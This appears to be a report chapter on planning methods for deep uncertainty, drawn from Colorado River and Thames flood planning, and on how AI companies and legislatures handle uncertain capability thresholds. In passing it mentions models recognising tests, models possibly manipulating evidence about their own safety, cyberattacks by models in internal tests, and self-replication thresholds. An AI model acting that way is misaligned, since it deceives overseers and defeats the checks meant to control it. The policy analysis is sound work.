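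## Planning methods for deep uncertainty and how they have performed

People who plan for rivers, floods and energy supplies often have to decide before the uncertainty narrows. Over the past thirty years they have developed methods for doing so. Most of the effort goes into finding better options, such as an AI release that the company can withdraw. Helgeson observes that many of these methods have no recognisable decision rule.

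### Robust Decision Making

In 1982 a British task force took two months to sail to the Falkland Islands. Sceptics at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, challenged colleagues who built combat simulations to use the time to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their models provided insight and not predictions. RAND researchers later developed Robust Decision Making, which uses imperfect models to find out what would make a plan fail. It has five steps:

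1. The people affected list the options, the uncertainties outside their control and the measures of success. Analysts supply a model that connects them.
2. A computer runs each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each a different combination of the uncertain values. Nobody has to say how likely each future is.
3. Analysts look for a short description of the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
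4. Everyone compares what each option protects and what it costs.
5. The planners add or change options to deal with the failures, then run the model again.

Helgeson illustrates the third step with a study of Boston's reservoirs. The city wanted a 95 percent chance of meeting demand in any year. The analysts worked backwards to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall at which the existing system would miss that target. Climate scientists then only had to judge how likely the future was to be "too dry", which is much easier than forecasting the whole climate. However, "too dry" doesn't distinguish a slight shortage from a disastrous one.

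### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. Agreements from 1922 and 1944 allocate 16.5 million acre-feet of its water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). From 2016 to 2025, the river's natural flow averaged 12.1 million acre-feet a year.

Seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, used Robust Decision Making in a study published in 2012. The analysts combined river flows, levels of demand and ways of running the dams into 23,508 futures. Under the existing rules, Lake Mead was likely to fall too low if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million, and the river had been that dry before.

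The analysts then tested packages of conservation, water reuse and desalination. In the model, a manager started the next measure whenever the level of either main reservoir or the previous five years' flow fell below a set value. Keeping the existing rules did badly in dry futures, and carrying out every measure wasted money in wet ones. The packages with these triggers did fairly well in both, though some still invested too little in the driest futures. In follow-up work, the RAND researcher Evan Bloom found that if the chance of a severe decline in flow reached about 30 percent, these packages would probably not be enough. The region would then need larger changes, such as water markets.

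The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) uses the same approach to replace rules that expire this year. The Bureau had invested in better flow predictions since 2004, with limited improvement. It now says its earlier probabilistic projections "did not convey the actual risks facing the system" and contributed to poor protection against the drought.

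This time the analysts used 400 futures. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), these came from climate models, recent records and a reconstruction of a sixteenth-century drought, among other sources. In about half of them, the river's average flow is lower than its average since 1988.

The Bureau wants to keep Lake Powell, the upstream reservoir, above 3,500 feet. If the lake falls ten feet below that, its dam can no longer generate power and may not be able to release enough water.

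| Plan | Largest yearly cut in deliveries (million acre-feet) | Average flow, 2027–2036, at which Lake Powell is likely to fall too low | Futures in which it never does, 2027–2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 19.6 or less | 4% |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 11.9 or less | 19% |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 12.5 or less | 35% |
| Chosen plan, as modelled | 3.6 | 10.1 or less | 58% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 9.3 or less | 81% |
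| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 8.1 or less | 94% |

If the next decade is like the last, the Supply Driven plan will probably let Lake Powell fall too low. The chosen plan becomes vulnerable at a flow about 15 percent below that of the driest ten years on record up to 2025. Two of the other plans protect the lake better, but they impose larger cuts on average and release less water downstream.

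The percentages in the last column are shares of the 400 futures, not probabilities. The analysts chose half of those futures partly because they differed from the rest, and they removed 996 unusually wet sequences before choosing. The chosen plan succeeds in 232 of the 400 futures, or 58 percent. If the analysts had left out 100 of the dry futures in which it fails, its score would have been 77 percent, with no change in the river. Robust satisficing has the same problem whenever someone has to count the "share" of possibilities.

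The flow thresholds depend less on how many futures of each kind the analysts included, but a plan can still fail when average flow is above its threshold. The chosen plan fails in 42 percent of the futures, although fewer than a quarter of the futures have an average flow as low as 10.1 million acre-feet. The order of the years probably explains much of this, since a few dry years in a row can empty a reservoir even in a decade with a reasonable average. The two measures also rank two of the plans differently, since Basic Coordination has a lower threshold than Supply Driven but succeeds in fewer futures.

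The previous rules, adopted in 2007, lasted about twenty years. The new plan is a ten-year framework, under which the government expects to issue detailed rules every two years. It allows larger cuts and a wider range of releases from Lake Powell. The term is shorter mainly because the seven states had failed to agree on long-term rules after four years of talks. The framework also requires consultation if Lake Powell is heading below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, but this is weaker than a trigger, which obliges someone to change course, because the framework doesn't specify what must follow the consultation.

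*The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water* (Gardner, 2026) reports that Lake Mead reached a record low on 7 August and Lake Powell about a week later. The government signed the new plan on 21 August. By then the two lakes together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in the 1960s, as the U.S. Department of the Interior reported in *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026).

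The record lows show the method's limits, but not that it failed, since nobody knows how low the lakes would be without the 2012 study. The states learned from the study what would make the system fail, but it couldn't make them agree on who should take less water.

### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

Planners using dynamic adaptive policy pathways start by finding each measure's threshold, which is how much change it can withstand before it stops meeting its goal. They then map the possible sequences of measures and decide how early they must act to switch from one to the next.

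The UK Environment Agency's plan for tidal flooding in London, approved in 2012, is the best-known example. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan is based on a sea-level rise of 90 cm by 2100 but can be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. It therefore doesn't depend on scientists first settling the dispute over ice sheets.

London's main flood defence is the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that close against storm tides. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) sets out four options for its future: improve it, add areas to store floodwater, build a new barrier, or build a barrier with locks. The barrier with locks could close for ordinary high tides as well as storms while still letting boats through, so the walls upstream would not have to be raised.

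The time needed to build a replacement determines when planners have to decide:

trigger level = threshold − yearly rise × years needed to respond

Suppose a barrier works until the sea has risen 60 cm, and a replacement takes 30 years to build. If the sea rises 10 mm a year, it will rise 30 cm during construction, so the city must commit to replacing the barrier by the time the sea has risen 30 cm. At 15 mm a year, it must commit by 15 cm, and at 20 mm a year, it must commit immediately. A planner who assumes 10 mm a year while the rate is climbing will decide too late.

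The Thames plan has ten indicators of change, which include sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of people at risk. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that the agency checks them every five years and updates the plan every ten. The 2021 review found that sea-level rise had accelerated over the last few decades and that the defences were deteriorating faster because of climate change. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what changed as a result of the first full update:

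| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose an option for the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Time needed to plan upgrades downstream | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Options for the barrier still favoured | 2 | All |

The new or improved barrier has to be working by 2070, so the earlier decision leaves 30 years for planning, approval and construction. The deadline for the downstream upgrades is still 2040. Planning for them could have started as late as 2035 if it took five years, but at 10 to 15 years it has to start between 2025 and 2030, not counting construction time. The planners had underestimated how long they would need to respond, and that kind of error can make an adaptive plan fail even if every sea-level forecast is right.

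Keeping all the options open also proved useful. The 2012 plan favoured improving the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, but the update found that the costs and benefits of all the options were now much closer. If the agency had committed to one site in 2012, it would have lost the chance to reconsider.

The Environment Agency has kept to its schedule so far and published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review in August 2026, according to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). But it owns only 12 percent of the estuary's flood defences, so most of the work depends on other landowners. The plan has not yet had its hardest test, because it has only had to change dates so far and the most expensive decision is still more than a decade away.

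### Info-gap analysis

RAND lists info-gap analysis among the methods for deep uncertainty. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed it for cases where someone has a best estimate but doesn't know how wrong it might be. The analyst sets a minimum acceptable result, then tests each option against larger and larger errors in the estimate until it no longer achieves that result. The most robust option is the one that still meets the minimum with the largest error.

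In the earlier release example, a company that requires a value of at least $5 million can accept full release if the chance of disaster is at most 2 percent, and staged release if it is at most 3.5 percent. If the company's best estimate is 1 percent, that estimate can be too low by up to 2.5 percentage points under staged release, but by only 1 point under full release.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that this method searches only near the first guess, which under deep uncertainty may be far from the truth. For example, the company's fourth option, spending on defences, is worth −$25 million at the first guess of a 1 percent chance of disaster, so it fails there and scores zero for robustness. But if the true chance were 8 percent, it would be the only option to meet the requirement.

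Defenders reply that the best estimate is the most sensible place to start, that the method sets no outer limit on the error, and that an analyst can repeat the search from several estimates. The first two points don't answer the objection, because the search for each option stops at its first failure, even if the option might succeed again farther away. Starting from several estimates does help, but an analyst who spreads them widely enough is doing much the same as Robust Decision Making.

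### Evidence that the methods improve decisions

Much of the testing has involved the researchers who developed the methods. They and others have run a few laboratory experiments on how people use the scenarios and charts that Robust Decision Making produces, and RAND has also tried them with working planners. Researchers can learn from these studies whether people understand a chart or choose differently after seeing it, but not whether the new choice would turn out better over thirty years. People in a laboratory also don't have to defend their choice to farmers who lose water. The developers say the methods need much more evaluation.

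Researchers have also compared the methods' advice with that of standard analysis. Standard economics recommends a carbon tax as the main way to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The RAND researchers David Robalino and Robert Lempert tested whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they picked 1,611 futures that all reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by mid-century. The tax alone did best if new technology spread easily and climate damage was low, though usually only by a little. Otherwise the combination did better. They then used a computer to search for plausible futures that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

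The researchers tried seriously to prove themselves wrong, but the computer could search only the futures that their model could produce. Such comparisons also tend to confuse the benefit of adaptable plans with the benefit of the method used to find them. The Colorado packages beat fixed plans mainly because they could adjust to conditions on the river, and an analyst who uses ordinary probabilities can consider such packages too. In the release example, the option to withdraw raised the expected value of a staged release without any special planning method. To find out what Robust Decision Making adds, researchers would have to give the same problem and the same amount of time to two groups of planners, one using the method and one not, and compare the options they come up with.

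Evaluations of adopted plans examine real decisions but lack a direct comparison. For example, we can't observe how the Thames would have fared without its adaptive plan. Organisations that choose these methods may also be better run than others, and the outcomes are decades away. There is reasonably good evidence that the methods reveal weaknesses in a plan and lead people to add options, but not yet that they make cities or rivers safer.

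### Using the methods for AI

Advocates have recommended these methods for AI policy, but no AI plan yet has a record comparable to those of the Colorado and Thames plans. The closest precedents are studies of other technologies. Edmundo Molina-Perez tested seven international policies for spreading clean energy against 12 climate scenarios combined with 300 sets of assumptions about technology. No policy worked in every future. In futures where poorer countries were slow to adopt clean energy, usually none met both the climate and cost targets.

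Energy modellers can require their scenarios to reproduce decades of data on growth and technology. Modellers of AI catastrophe have no such record, and their results would cover only the routes to disaster they had thought to include. Leaving out an important route would distort the results, as the missing reactions did in ozone research.

The third step of Robust Decision Making is useful even without a good model. In the release example, staged release is worth less than delay once the chance of disaster exceeds 6 percent. If a company and its critics can't agree on the probability, they could instead ask what would have to be true for it to be that high, and look for evidence of those conditions.

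Adaptive plans are harder to transfer, because they rely on conditions that AI meets only in part:

| Condition | Colorado and Thames | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slow change | Sea level and average flow shift over decades | Some measures of ability double within months |
| Observable signals | Gauges measure water levels directly | Models may recognise tests, and much use is private |
| Time to respond | Decades for a barrier, months for water cuts | A company can shut off a model it hosts quickly, but new safeguards and laws take longer |
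| Reversible steps | Water cuts are reversible, a new barrier mostly is not | A company can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights |

Under the trigger formula, the point at which a developer must act depends heavily on how fast the time horizon grows. Suppose a developer needs a year to build safeguards for agents with a time horizon of 100 hours. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, as METR's data suggest under the standard model, it grows almost sevenfold in that year, so the developer must start when it reaches about 14 hours. Doubling times between 3.7 and 5.1 months give triggers between 11 and 20 hours.

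METR's estimates can easily be off by a factor of two, which is equivalent to 4.3 months of progress. The developer could therefore use up a third of its year before it knew it should have started. It could compensate by setting the trigger much lower, though it would then sometimes build safeguards too early, or by preparing safeguards in advance so that it needs less time to respond.

Adaptive plans are best suited to staged releases of hosted models, because the company can watch how customers use the model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. But while water planners can see a reservoir falling months or years before a shortage, an AI company may get no clear warning before a disaster, in which case only precautions taken before the release can help.

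## How AI companies and governments decide on uncertain evidence

AI companies tie many of their precautions to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability they have decided in advance call for stronger safeguards. Tests often can't show whether a model has reached a threshold, and companies and legislators have chosen different ways to handle that uncertainty.

### When a company can't tell whether a model has crossed

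Anthropic at first treated uncertainty about a model's abilities as a reason not to release it without stronger safeguards. An earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or stronger safeguards were in place. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon, so it applied the stronger safeguards without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

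Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The current edition (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one careful developer stopped. It therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The requirement for a strong argument that a model is safe is now among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone.

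Uncertainty alone therefore no longer stops a release. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in a risk report, and its chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and the work can go ahead. Its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI has acted on suspicion at both levels. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent would help a novice cause severe harm.

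The Critical level became an issue in August 2026 with OpenAI's model Astra. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out critical abilities in cyberattack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, described the evidence as preliminary, but the company was already securing its research environments and monitoring more of its models' written reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that the new monitoring required about 20 percent more computing. OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework.

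Two weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that, after further tests, the company believed the model did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Waiting was worthwhile here because the evidence could arrive within weeks and would change what safeguards the model needed.

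Under its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds set below the levels of concern, which it calls critical capability levels. The margin is meant to alert the company before a model reaches a critical level. In August 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company added precautions while it kept investigating whether the model had reached the critical level.

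A buffer is a sensible response to a wide range, but someone has to choose its size. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer, measured in the computing power used to train a model. In October 2024 the company replaced it with more general requirements, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to determine the right size. That is reasonable, but immature science is also a reason for a larger buffer.

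All three companies have therefore taken precautions without being able to confirm that their models had reached a risk threshold. They have also left themselves room to do less if competitors do less. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind's framework says that its measures protect the public fully only if other developers adopt similar ones.

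### What counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has had the most public test. Under its policy, the threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met by "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

- The company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.
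- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Each condition sets a different standard of proof. Plausibility is a low standard and "likely" is a higher one, but the policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be before it "expects" something.

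Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If baseline progress multiplies a combined measure of computing power and efficiency by 9 in a year, doubling the rate multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. An acceleration of 1.97 would multiply it by about 76. METR estimated an acceleration of about 2 for October and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3, which in this example gives factors from about 17 to 729.

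On that estimate, the chance that progress had doubled was roughly even. Whether a company would have declared the threshold crossed therefore depended more on its standard of evidence than on any plausible refinement of the estimate. A company that treats a threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out would have had to declare it crossed, but the evidence fell far short of what a company would need to be 95 percent sure.

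Anthropic also changed the definition twice in 2026, in April and July. In July, after the question had come up in discussion, it decided that the threshold isn't met if AI makes research dramatically faster but the overall pace of progress stays the same, perhaps because ideas are getting harder to find. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

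In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2, but it was less sure of its assessment than before. Axios quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

METR criticised the public version of the report for understating the acceleration, because readers could not tell that the private figures implied 1.97, just short of the threshold. METR thought the July models might already have crossed it, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

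The company's position then changed in the papers it filed to sell shares to the public:

| Date (2026) | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
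| 10 November | It had determined that the threshold was met |

Anthropic based the last statement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. It can therefore be consistent with the previous day's statement, which concerned a single model. Cotra had gone further on 6 November, when she concluded from METR's report and the policy's wording that the company had already crossed the threshold.

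The case for deciding based on expectations is strong because measures of progress lag behind the research that produces them. A company that waits for a clear trend will act after the faster research has happened, and Anthropic had just admitted to noticing one acceleration too late. There was also some support for the condition that acceleration be likely to grow. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent that growth.

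But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, among other material, so METR could not publish them. The company did not specify which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies that sell shares can face legal penalties for leaving important risks out of a prospectus, which may be why investors learned of the decision first.

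### What followed from the decision

The policy attaches five plans to the threshold. Anthropic intends to do ambitious research on security, record and analyse all critical work on AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, search for ways around its own safeguards more effectively than outside participants do, and publish risk reports on all of this with outside review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished one such goal, an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, on 6 October, a month before the threshold decision, so the decision can't have caused it.

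The policy requires a full outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if the company concludes that it crosses the research threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming a model that meets it, so it is unclear whether the requirement already applies. The planned risk reports should have outside review either way, and the next one is due by February 2027 under the company's three-to-six-month schedule.

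The duty to delay is much harder to trigger than the threshold. Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It makes a similar commitment if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. The duty does not apply under a wide range of possibilities about its competitors, though the policy leaves Anthropic free to pause for other reasons.

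Anthropic did slow down voluntarily. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company had also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. Amodei described the delay as proactive and not a response to any incident. The article doesn't connect either step to the threshold decision.

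Amodei himself had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company takes four months to build a successor, a 14-day wait adds at most about 12 percent to that time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days adds 50 to 75 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because the previous model can keep helping during the wait. The company gained time for security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. How much that reduced the risk depends on how serious those issues were.

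### Who has to prove what in law

When the evidence is inconclusive, whoever carries the burden of proof tends to lose. In the release example, delay was the best option if the chance of a disaster was above 6 percent, and the wide range implies a 10 percent probability that it was. For the same model, a company that had to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance was below 6 percent would fail, and so would a regulator that had to show it was probably above 6 percent.

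| Law or proposal | Who has to show what | Release with the wide range |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer must judge the risk acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty | Hard to justify |
| California's SB 53 | The developer must publish its framework and risk assessments | Allowed |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer has similar duties to disclose | Allowed |
| Draft US bill of October 2026 | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Allowed unless the government can prove its case |

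The European code, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring proof from the developer. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. That judgement must include a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment, such as the possibility that tests failed to show the model's full ability. A company can decline to sign, but it must then show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. From August 2026, the Act gives the European Commission power to fine developers and to restrict or recall a model. The developer still makes the first judgement about its own model, so the burden of proof is lighter in practice than the code's wording suggests.

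California's law, in force since January 2026, lets a developer release a model whose risk it can't bound, provided that it is open about its assessment. The developer must publish how it assesses catastrophic risk, must not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state has to prove a violation in court.

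New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

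The federal draft puts the heaviest burden on the government. Anthropic had been circulating it in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the draft would also have overridden some state laws, and that the company promised to rewrite that wording. A court that requires "imminent" risk must consider timing as well as probability. An official who thinks a model has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster within the next five years could not meet that test, even though the figures in the example imply that such a model should not be released.

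*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The last two would restrict companies before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous. The proposal is an early outline and has no legal force.

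### The dispute over acting before the evidence is firm

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in its second edition in February 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, they may lock in measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may leave society exposed to a danger that develops faster than they can respond.

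Supporters of evidence-based policy stress the risk of regulating too early. Their best argument is that people who understand a danger poorly will write poor rules against it, and that laws are hard to repeal. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that evidence should guide which risks governments address and how, and that governments should help produce it through testing, disclosure and protection for independent researchers.

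Anthropic's record supports the case against writing specific AI risk thresholds into law early. Its first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A year later, the company concluded that the abilities it had in mind didn't call for those safeguards. It also had to change its definition of research acceleration within months. A company can correct such mistakes in one board meeting, but a legislature that had copied either rule into law might have kept it for a decade.

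Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for evidence can be used to delay regulation. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades calling for more research into whether smoking caused cancer. The paper argues that evidence about AI is scarce partly because companies control access to it, so a high standard of proof rewards companies that don't look for evidence or don't publish it. It concludes that regulation should first make companies produce evidence.

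This is the better argument about who should have to look for evidence of risk. Anthropic's August report and its redactions show how much a company can leave out without stating anything false. But the comparison with tobacco is limited, because tobacco companies disputed a link that doctors had already documented in large numbers of patients, whereas there is no record of AI catastrophes to dispute. A sceptic who asks for evidence may simply be unconvinced, and even if they have a bad motive for doubting the danger, that doesn't show the danger is real.

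A standard of proof also implies a view of how bad each mistake is. Someone who will act only when 95 percent sure of danger treats a needless restriction as 19 times as bad as a missed danger. In the release example, full release loses $75 million if the chance of disaster is 10 percent, and delay gives up $24 million if it is 0.1 percent. If those are the only two possibilities, delay is the better choice when the probability that the chance of disaster is 10 percent exceeds 24 ÷ (24 + 75), or about 24 percent.

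The defenders of firm evidence can answer with the same formula. If a mistaken rule stayed in force and did ten times as much harm as one delay, the cut-off would rise to 76 percent. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how easily a measure can be undone. Amodei considers a complete halt undesirable partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, a harm that neither calculation includes. Critics can reply that every company can make this argument about its rivals, and that this keeps a race going even when most participants would prefer to slow down.

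### Measures that don't depend on the answer

Both sides of the dispute support measures that produce evidence. These measures are easier to justify when the range of risk estimates is wide, because they are useful whether the risk is high or low.

Incident reporting is the option that requires the fewest resources. Laws in California and New York require it, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called in September 2026 for common international measurements and reporting protocols. According to Amodei, the United States and China have also agreed to set up an incident hotline. Reports can change an assessment. For example, cyberattacks by Anthropic's models during internal tests contributed to a higher risk rating. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how common incidents are, because a company that looks harder will report more. Nobody knows yet whether the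 reporting laws have prevented any harm.

Outside access has spread quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR's staff had far more access for their study of research acceleration, but Anthropic redacted far more of the evidence. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR, would examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring under rules covering disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

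There is some evidence that giving reviewers access improves what companies disclose. After reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. METR's November review showed how close the private figures were to the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later, though nobody outside the company can tell whether the review influenced that decision. Reviewers will also need to be more sceptical as AI does more of the research. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may then produce much of the evidence about their own safety and might be able to manipulate it.

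Staged release costs companies more, and it doesn't address the risk from models used inside the company. In August, Anthropic had no plans to release its strongest model, which it called Model 2, but its staff could still use it. An analyst told Axios that a company that held back releases without pausing internally would probably reach human-level AI first. The 14-day wait is meant to apply staging inside the company, and Amodei has not ruled out extending it.
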